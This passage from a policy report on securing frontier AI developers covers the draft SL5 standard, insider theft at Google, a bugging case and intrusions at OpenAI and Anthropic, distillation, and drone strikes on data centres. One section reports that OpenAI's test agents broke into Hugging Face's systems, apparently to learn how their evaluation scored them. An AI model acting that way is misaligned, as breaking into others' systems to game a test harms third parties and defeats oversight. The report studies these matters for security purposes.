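The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, began in March 2025. It had around 40 members that May, and its technical group alone had about 100 people by March 2026. It aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting, which a company can't arrange in six months.

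Under the draft, all work on protected models would happen on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in still more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with machines that run only approved code. The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, including shielding against radio emissions. Staff would not be allowed to enter the most sensitive areas alone.

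Many developers would like to spread a training run over several sites, but these rules could make that difficult. The sites have to exchange large updates, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave could delay each one for days. The draft would require staff to carry these updates on encrypted drives, and it acknowledges that this may make distributed training infeasible.

Current chips also fall short of the draft, which calls for AI chips that protect themselves even if the host computer is compromised. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host's processor to protect their memory, and chip makers need years to add this protection. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

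A first draft and a larger membership are progress, but they don't show that any developer is more secure. Changes in the chips and buildings that developers order would be better evidence.

### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

Gladstone has a financial incentive to emphasise the danger it describes, because it sells advice on it. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, runs an AI security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers and data-centre operators among the participants, and some of them could sell the equipment that a stricter standard would require. Developers have an incentive to play down the danger when they speak to customers and investors, although a large developer might welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

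None of this makes the findings wrong, since people who know the subject usually work in it. A more practical problem is that some people worked on more than one of the assessments. Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both the IAPS report and RAND's second report, and several security chiefs who advised RAND in 2024 also contributed to the SL5 draft. Agreement between these assessments should therefore count for less than agreement between assessments with no contributors in common.

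### Is state-level protection feasible within a few years?

RAND's illustrative five-year timeline, counted from 2024, ends in 2029, the Task Force's target year. Both timelines assume an early start. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary standard. If he is right, a developer that wants SL5 in 2029 needs new buildings, and those it is constructing now may never qualify. IAPS makes the milder point that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start.

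Money and time may not be enough to protect AI developers. RAND points out that US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Nobody has measured how much the strictest protection would slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign citizens, and doubts that engineers would move to the desert to work beside the machines. At the fourth level for protecting methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, require staff to report certain relationships, and allow remote work only from approved places. If research stopped for the whole of the Task Force's six-month switch, the developer in the earlier example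 would lose its entire six-month lead.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests limiting the cost by first protecting the riskiest internal models, including versions without safety training, and aiming for at least SL4. This seems the most practical proposal because a company could learn what the controls cost before imposing them on everyone.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the protected model must also serve customers. RAND thought in 2024 that no one could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and Thiergart did not know whether a developer could serve customers at all under SL5. The Task Force mainly considers a developer close to fully automating its research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Reaching SL5 by 2029 for a few unreleased models in purpose-built sites looks difficult but possible for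 such a company. A developer that still depends on sales of its newest model would have to give up much of its income to get the same protection.

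## Case reports: spying, insider theft and break-ins at AI developers

None of the best-known cases at AI developers involves a confirmed theft of model weights. Intruders and insiders have mostly sought employees' chat messages, design documents and conversations in meetings. Responses have varied widely between companies, and within the same company over time. OpenAI did not tell the police or the public about an intruder in 2023. In 2026, it called in the FBI over a hidden recorder, and agents arrested one of its engineers nine days after the company found the device.

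### The intruder OpenAI kept quiet about

In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the police, because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in from The New York Times in July 2024, more than a year later.

OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. But if those channels contained details about GPT-4, an intruder could have read them by taking over any one employee's account.

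Staying silent made sense for OpenAI as a private company, because disclosure would have embarrassed it and much of the benefit would have gone to other developers, who could have checked their systems for the same intruder. But OpenAI ruled out a foreign government on its own evidence, without asking a government for help. A company can't reliably detect a government's involvement in the most sophisticated operations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, was more worried. After the hack, he shared an internal memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", with some board members.

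### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he first uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and finished that series of uploads on 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

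A start-up in China offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at his office.

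The original indictment, which the US Department of Justice announced in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* in March 2024, describes how Google found out. In December 2023 the company noticed Ding uploading more files. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted Google's information. Later that month Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his network activity records and found the earlier year of uploads, evidence it had held for more than a year without recognising it.

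A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge threw out all the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates mattered because Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023. The ruling was about what prosecutors could prove about Ding's state of mind, so it is little evidence of whether the Chinese government wanted the files.

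On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Each theft count against Ding carried a maximum of ten years in prison, the Los Angeles Times reported when prosecutors first charged him, in *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, but the judge went above it because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. For an engineer who hopes to found a large AI company, a year in prison more than three years after the theft may look like an acceptable risk. In October, the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according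 to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions can hurt businesses that expected to gain from a theft, even if nobody there ever stands trial in the United States.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. They found it during a routine check, according to a Financial Times report cited in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

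After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which previously had none. On 5 October the camera recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, looking behind the television. He had no authority to use the room. That day he also left a bag unattended elsewhere in the office, and security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder, according to the criminal complaint described in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and made its first public statement on 13 October, the day the court unsealed the complaint.

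Waiting gave OpenAI much better evidence. Until then it had footage of Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, which proves little about someone who worked in the building. An early announcement might also have allowed a guilty employee to leave. Prosecutors pointed out that Alfozan held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). His lawyer replied that he had an interview for US citizenship in November and no plan to flee. Prosecutors cited a Twitter employee, accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the country before he was charged.

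OpenAI said that its own AI models helped it understand the device and identify who had planted it. ACS, an Australian professional body for the technology industry, reproduces the full statement, which gives no detail about how the models did this. OpenAI has a commercial interest in crediting its models, but the claim is plausible because Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and executives' calendars, and a model could search records of such questions quickly. Prosecutors' public case relies on camera footage, the bag and the questions themselves, none of which confirms that a model identified him.

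According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), the device was a small circuit board with a microphone, a model that costs $24 on Amazon, though the company called it sophisticated. Access to the building mattered far more than the equipment. Even RAND's lowest security level, SL1, is meant for attackers who can spend up to $1,000.

OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. But a prosecutor told the court that by late November investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's own devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. In court filings, prosecutors described AI-generated transcripts, recordings sorted by date and content, and some uploads to the file-sharing service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's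 *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). They also said he had photographed a confidential document about a partnership. At least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's public statement, which covered weights, source code and customer data but not conversations or partnership documents. But a reader who took the statement to mean that nothing important had leaked would have been badly misled. Prosecutors said the recordings ran throughout September, while OpenAI thinks someone installed the recorder only two days before staff found it. If both are right, OpenAI had missed weeks of other recordings before it found the device.

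A grand jury indicted Alfozan for unlawfully intercepting conversations, a much narrower case than the headlines suggested, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Later that month prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that one prosecutor told a hearing on 24 November that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, who had refused bail in October, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond and said there was no "spy story" at that point. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

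Prosecutors point to Alfozan's frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. According to a court filing, he was also in touch with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers deny any covert ties and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. Much of this dispute doesn't affect the interception charge, because prosecutors don't have to prove who the recordings were for. Ding's espionage convictions failed on a similar question.

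Employers handle some insider cases without the police. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer it accused of taking files to OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they had reportedly passed to an outside AI safety organisation, ACS notes. If so, rules against spying can also stop employees from telling outsiders about dangers they have seen.

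### Outsiders who got in during 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began releasing Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. On the same day an unauthorised group reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic said it was investigating. In March, Anthropic revealed information about the model too early through a misconfigured publishing system, and accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

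Anthropic could cut off the group's access to Mythos Preview, which it could not have done if the group had copied the weights. But the limited release was meant to control who could use the model, and that control failed through a supplier on the first day. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same problem for airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but remain exposed to bags transferred from other airlines.

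In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they got into some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code, according to the firm's account in NDTV. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. It added that the repository doesn't contain all of its code or its model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

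On RAND's scale, a team of three falls between the limits for SL2 and SL3. Three people who could get this far had found a serious weakness, at least in the protection of OpenAI's code. But RAND chose those limits in 2024, and if AI models now do much of the work, a small team may be able to run an operation that once took a much larger one. A developer could then become less safe without changing anything in its own systems. Large code repositories also used to have some protection because they were hard to understand, but an AI model can read one quickly and find the valuable parts.

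In late October another security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included some business contact information for customers and partners, and a set of basic user account records. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic didn't deny, in the reply Reuters reported, that the intruders read the Slack channels. Cathedral had an incentive to make the breach sound impressive, and Anthropic had an incentive to play it down. The disagreement matters because the contact records would mostly concern Anthropic's customers, whereas discussions of model details could help a rival build a better model.

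Both security firms announced what they had done. An intelligence service that found the same weaknesses would have kept quiet and gone on reading.

### Hugging Face, attacked by another company's AI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

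Hugging Face therefore went public before OpenAI had identified the attacker. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI decided on its own that the intruder who had hacked it was harmless, and told no one outside the company. Early disclosure worries customers and may alert an attacker that the victim is watching, but it also lets others look for a connection with their own systems. The public record doesn't establish whether Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise the attack as its agents' work, but the order of events is consistent with that.

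The attack does not fit well into categories that assume a human attacker with a motive. The research organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI's test was scoring them. Hugging Face could not have deterred them with the threat of prison. Officials instead turned to the company that ran them, and in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over what he called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI is an American company with customers and a planned stock-market listing, so it has far more to lose from an investigation than a foreign intelligence service does.

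### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a competitor sends a model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This doesn't require a break-in. If the answers include worked reasoning, the new model can also learn how to approach similar problems.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation that it suspected was by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its restrictions, including by using intermediaries that hid where requests came from. That month, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

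That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The amount of data is also small. At 4 kilobytes per answer, or several hundred words, all 16 million would come to 64 gigabytes, about 6% of a one-terabyte weights file. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave would not stop this, because the answers go out through the same connection that serves paying customers. Even a developer that protected its weights perfectly at SL5 could lose some of their value this way for as long as it sold access to the model.

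Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, and showing less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. These measures also mean that honest users face more checks or see less of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other developers. Bono expects companies to underspend on this kind of pooling. Anthropic's statement counts only slightly against his prediction, because it is weak evidence of how much companies actually share.

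Outsiders can't check most of these allegations, because the developers hold the account records. The developers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. When *Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used in its training would have included some AI-written text. Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. A company still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to make much use of other models' answers.

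### How the companies responded

The table lists the main cases. No court has yet tried the recorder case, so its entry in the second column gives what prosecutors allege.

| Case | What someone took or reached | How it came to light | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 from internal Slack channels | The New York Times reported it in 2024 | Told staff and the board, but not the police or the public |
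| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and supercomputer software | Google noticed later uploads, then checked older records | Cut off his access; federal prosecution followed |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorised use of a restricted Anthropic model | Reports that an outside group had reached it | Said it was investigating |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Its systems, entered by OpenAI's test agents | Hugging Face announced it | Disclosed the attack within three days |
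| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' accounts and a large code repository | The intruders reported it | Thanked them and added protections |
| Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | Dozens of meetings and a confidential document | A routine check of the room | Installed a camera, called the FBI, dismissed the engineer, then made a statement |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Slack channels, by Cathedral's account; contact and account records, by Anthropic's | The intruders announced it | Acknowledged a breach of limited data |
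| Distillation, 2025–26 | Large numbers of model answers | OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers | Restricted access, accused the companies in public and, at Anthropic, shared warning signs |

Both criminal cases concern insiders, and in both the employer ended up working with the authorities. These two cases don't show that companies usually report insiders to the police, because a case that ends in a quiet resignation, unlike a prosecution, leaves almost no public record. The table would look much the same if companies settled nine such cases privately for every one they referred to the FBI.

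The people in these cases were also unusually easy to catch. Ding presented his company to investors while still working for Google. The owner of the second recorder, if prosecutors are right, left it in a bag with his own ID. The security firms that broke into OpenAI and Anthropic wanted people to know. A trained agent would do none of these things, so the cases are a poor guide to whether or how a developer would find one. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means half a dozen more are out there. His number is a guess, and his firm benefits when companies worry about spies, but he is probably right that there are others.

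Public statements have tended to be accurate but narrow. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 break-in at the time, and later said the intruder had reached only company-wide Slack channels. In October 2026, Anthropic mentioned contact and account records, and OpenAI's statement about the recorder listed assets that were apparently safe. Outsiders should therefore note what a statement leaves out, especially internal conversations, which were among the targets in three of these cases.

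According to public accounts, every victim continued development. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, according to Axios, but in response to what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. The victims' decisions to continue fit the prediction that a private developer will seldom slow down to improve its security. They are weak support because none of the known thefts clearly eliminated a developer's lead, and because a company that cared a great deal about the public harm might also have decided that leaked messages and recorded meetings were no reason to stop.

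## Case reports: attacks on data centres and their power supply

In 2026 military strikes damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. No frontier developer has publicly reported losing a training run to these strikes. They are good evidence of how a data centre fails under attack and how long it stays down, but weaker evidence of what a frontier developer would suffer. Most of the buildings ran ordinary online services such as banking, email and delivery apps, which are much easier to move to another site than a training run.

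### How the damage spread in the Gulf

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into availability zones, and the UAE region had three. A zone is one data centre or a small group of them with its own power, cooling and network connections. AWS keeps the zones physically apart so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the UAE zones and started a fire, according to the AWS (2026) incident log. The fire brigade cut the building's power while it put out the fire, including the backup generators that would have kept the data centre running in a grid failure. About seventeen hours later, AWS reported trouble in a second UAE zone, which had also lost power. Three minutes before that report, it had begun investigating a failure in Bahrain, according to a copy of its Bahrain log in Pingoru's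 *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

AWS eventually confirmed that drones had hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that another had struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some places water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment. Cooling systems also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

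AWS designs its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and the service kept working normally after the first UAE zone went offline. When the second failed, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve files. Machines already running in the undamaged zone kept running, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region, and the website they use to manage their systems stopped working properly. Businesses that reported disruption included the delivery and ride-hailing company Careem and three large UAE banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

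This kind of design relies on zones failing independently. If each of three zones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same day about three times in a million days, or roughly once in 900 years. That calculation doesn't apply when a single attacker chooses the targets, because Iran's reasons for hitting one zone were likely to be reasons for hitting the next.

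### What AWS told its customers

For the first five hours, AWS described the problem as a localised power issue. It then mentioned the objects and the fire, but took about a day and a half to say publicly that drones were responsible. In the meantime, it advised customers who needed to recover quickly to restart their systems in another zone of the same region or in a different region. Customers who stayed in the region and picked the wrong zone would have lost service again the next morning.

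AWS may not have known for certain what had hit the building, or may not have been free to say. But customers who hear only of a "power issue" are likely to expect the power to be restored, and may not consider the risk of another drone strike. Saying little about the cause of an attack can therefore harm the people who rely on the company attacked.

After the second UAE zone failed, AWS told customers to move to another region. By the end of 2 March it was suggesting that all customers with systems in the Middle East, including those whose systems still worked, back up their data and consider moving out of the Middle East. Its estimates for the UAE steadily worsened.

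| When | What AWS expected for the UAE |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery within several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day, and later that day a "prolonged" recovery |
| After further strikes in March and April | Several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in the first zone hit; work continuing on the other two |

The Times of Israel reported that AWS said in September it had tried every option for restoring customers' remaining data in its Bahrain region, which went offline in April after a second zone was damaged. This was the company's first public statement on the damage since April, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. On 3 March, AWS had begun sending its Bahrain updates privately to affected customers. Neither AWS nor Iran has published how much data the strikes destroyed.

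The war explains part of the delay. Tom's Hardware noted that an uneasy truce made it risky to begin repairs, since the buildings could be hit again, and that a chip shortage could also slow the work. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* reports that in July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with missiles, in revenge for an American strike on an Iranian nuclear facility. AWS dates the loss of the region to April, so if both accounts are right, the July missiles hit a site that was already out of service.

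Centrum.cz reports that AWS suspended billing in the damaged regions and had given customers $150 million in credits by the end of April. Such losses give a cloud company some reason to protect its buildings, but credits seldom cover what a customer loses when the only copy of its data disappears.

### Iran's reasons, its threats and building in the Gulf

*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guard said AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a contractor for the US Air Force, said the military keeps its more sensitive work in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected.

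There is some reason to doubt Iran's account. Of the three buildings, Iran says it chose to target the one in Bahrain, but AWS says that is the only one the drones did not hit directly. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a drone that had been shot down. Iran may have aimed at the building and missed, or it may have claimed credit for an accident.

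The claim still matters to frontier developers. Kahn writes that the US military ran Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, and that several news organisations reported its use in choosing targets during the strikes on Iran. If an enemy treats any building owned by the same cloud company as part of that work, a developer's military contract can put other customers' computers at risk in a country where the military does not use the model, and the developer would bear little of the harm.

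On 31 March Iran named 18 American technology companies as legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Meta. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner. Iran never struck the campus, and the public record can't show whether it was bluffing, feared retaliation or ran out of time before the truce.

Companies have mostly continued operating in the region. AWS said it remained committed to its customers in both countries. After the October strikes on Russia, Mint still listed AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google as operating data centres in the Middle East. The clearest change of plan is the UAE's interest in dispersed and underground sites.

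The companies could consider the danger serious and still carry on, because they have already spent heavily on buildings they can't move. Kahn also noted soon after the first strikes that the Gulf still offered cheap energy and plenty of money. Connor Martin, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the attacks to make future projects there harder to justify. Plans for new sites will therefore be a better test of how much the strikes changed than decisions about existing ones.

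### Two operators in the Russia–Ukraine war

On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in a *Scientific American* article republished by Interfax-Ukraine. This protection was expensive. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said the company had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack.

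Ukrainian drones struck three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. They hit its data centre at Sasovo on 8 October and a second site two days later, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026). The strikes disrupted email, payments, navigation, taxis and food deliveries.

The three sites also housed three supercomputers built on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. The strikes were the closest known case to an attack on a frontier developer's training hardware. Stokel-Walker reports damage to AI infrastructure, but it is unclear how many of the chips were destroyed or whether Yandex was training a model at the time. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but inferred that it was considerable because two of the sites were still down. His comments appear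 in a Politico report republished by Antena 3 as *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. He expects Yandex to struggle to replace the equipment because of sanctions and high global demand.

The two cases are hard to compare because MiroHost lost one building, while Yandex lost the use of several within days. Yandex also runs a search engine, a map and a taxi network, which are more complex to move than a web host's services. Russian law limits what companies can store abroad. Yandex also had few alternatives in Russia, since most of the other data centres that support its cloud are small, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*.

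Still, the location of MiroHost's spare computers explains much of the difference between its case and AWS's. AWS's zones in the UAE were separate buildings with separate power supplies, but Iran could reach all of them and was already at war in the region. MiroHost's spare computers were in three NATO countries, which Russia has strong reasons not to bomb. As the theory predicts, a private company can hardly punish a state, but it can put its backup where another government already threatens to punish an attack.

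Most cloud customers could buy similar protection. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that many don't, because spreading work over several regions costs more and is technically complicated.

Early reports can also exaggerate what a strike achieved. TechRadar reported that automated web traffic from Russia had fallen almost to zero after the Yandex strikes. Tom's Hardware then cited figures indicating that the traffic had merely moved to other hosts. The figures came from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic.

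### Is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of war, an attacker may target only military objectives. Kubo Mačák, an expert in the field, says in a Politico report carried by Antena 3 that a data centre qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a concrete military advantage. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm out of proportion to that advantage.

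Mačák thinks there could be grounds for treating a data centre as a military objective if the attacker knows that it holds military secrets or runs AI tools for the armed forces. Iran's stated reason for striking the Bahrain site fits this poorly. Fars said the strike was meant to find out what role the site played, which would mean Iran did not know beforehand. The Revolutionary Guard's version is legally stronger, but only if AWS ran military work in that building.

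Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the data centres Russia attacked. One Russian strike in Kyiv killed four people and cut off internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechRadar, so the military advantage would have had to be substantial to justify the strike. Ukraine's strikes aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. But a senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that they could attack data centres too, and revenge alone is not a military advantage. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, said the attacks on Russian data centres probably broke the law.

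He may be right, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what each building was running. Cloud computing also makes the second condition harder to meet. If an army can move its work to another country within minutes, destroying one building gains the attacker little, and the harm falls mainly on civilian customers who had no backup.

An attack on a large training site might do little harm to civilians, because few depend on it from day to day, and might delay the enemy for a long time, because its work can't move quickly. But an unfinished model is not yet contributing to any military action. The law also considers an object's intended future use, so a contract to supply the finished model to an army would help an attacker argue that the site was a lawful target. A developer that trains a general-purpose model and sells it to everyone, including armed forces, is an intermediate case with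 no settled answer.

### Why a training run is harder to move than a website

Each visitor to a website makes a separate request, and any computer with a copy of the site can answer it. If one building burns down, the operator directs visitors to another. A developer can protect a finished model in much the same way by running copies in several places.

Training splits one enormous calculation across thousands of chips, which must exchange results before any of them can take the next step. If an attack disables a large share of the chips, the developer needs another cluster of similar size with similarly fast connections. Mint notes that small data centres close to users can take over some other kinds of work, but can't replace the large clusters that train advanced models.

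A reserve like MiroHost's would be very expensive at the scale of a large AI data centre. Help Net Security reports an estimate that Project Rainier, the site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. A duplicate would need as many chips and as much power again. No company would leave a second site of that size idle in case the first was attacked. It would use the second site to serve customers or run experiments, and after an attack it would have to decide which of those to interrupt. If it could free only half as many chips as a training run had been using, a run with two months left would take at least four.

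Moving the checkpoint is easy by comparison if the connection is fast. A ten-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over two hours to send at ten gigabits per second. But if hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, as in the earlier example, sending it takes 116 days. Staff could instead carry it out on encrypted drives, as the draft SL5 standard proposes for other large transfers, but they would have to do this regularly, before any attack. A developer with strong protections against theft therefore needs a separate plan for recovering from the bombing of a data centre.

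Even a developer with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere could therefore lose months of access to chips. Whether it also lost its lead would depend on how much other compute it could use and what its rivals did in the meantime.

### What a private owner may do about drones

Data centres have fences, guards and cameras to protect against attackers on the ground, and industry standards also emphasise that threat. An attack from the air can shut down a site without hitting the computers, because the cooling units and generators often stand in the open. According to Kahn, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that disabling some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

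Data-centre owners can take some precautions without outside help. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, told Stokel-Walker that they could build protective screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets or screens to hinder surveillance from above. They can also combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching drones. A few minutes' warning might be enough to get staff into a shelter.

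Aviation law usually forbids private data centre owners from jamming a drone's signals or shooting it down without official permission. Even with permission, jamming doesn't work on newer drones that send no radio control signals, and radio sensors can't detect them. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. No company could supply that on its own, so the strongest protection depends on what governments are willing or obliged to provide.

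Olshansky doubts that physical protection can work in a war zone. He says no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit, and he considers burying a data centre deep underground unrealistic. He thinks two copies are always better than one, however well protected that one is. This is sound advice for a web host, which can rent a second copy fairly cheaply. But a second training site costs about as much as the first, so screens, burial and a safer location deserve more consideration for training. Martin points out that large countries such as the United States and China can build far from likely conflicts.

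### Arson, break-ins and protest

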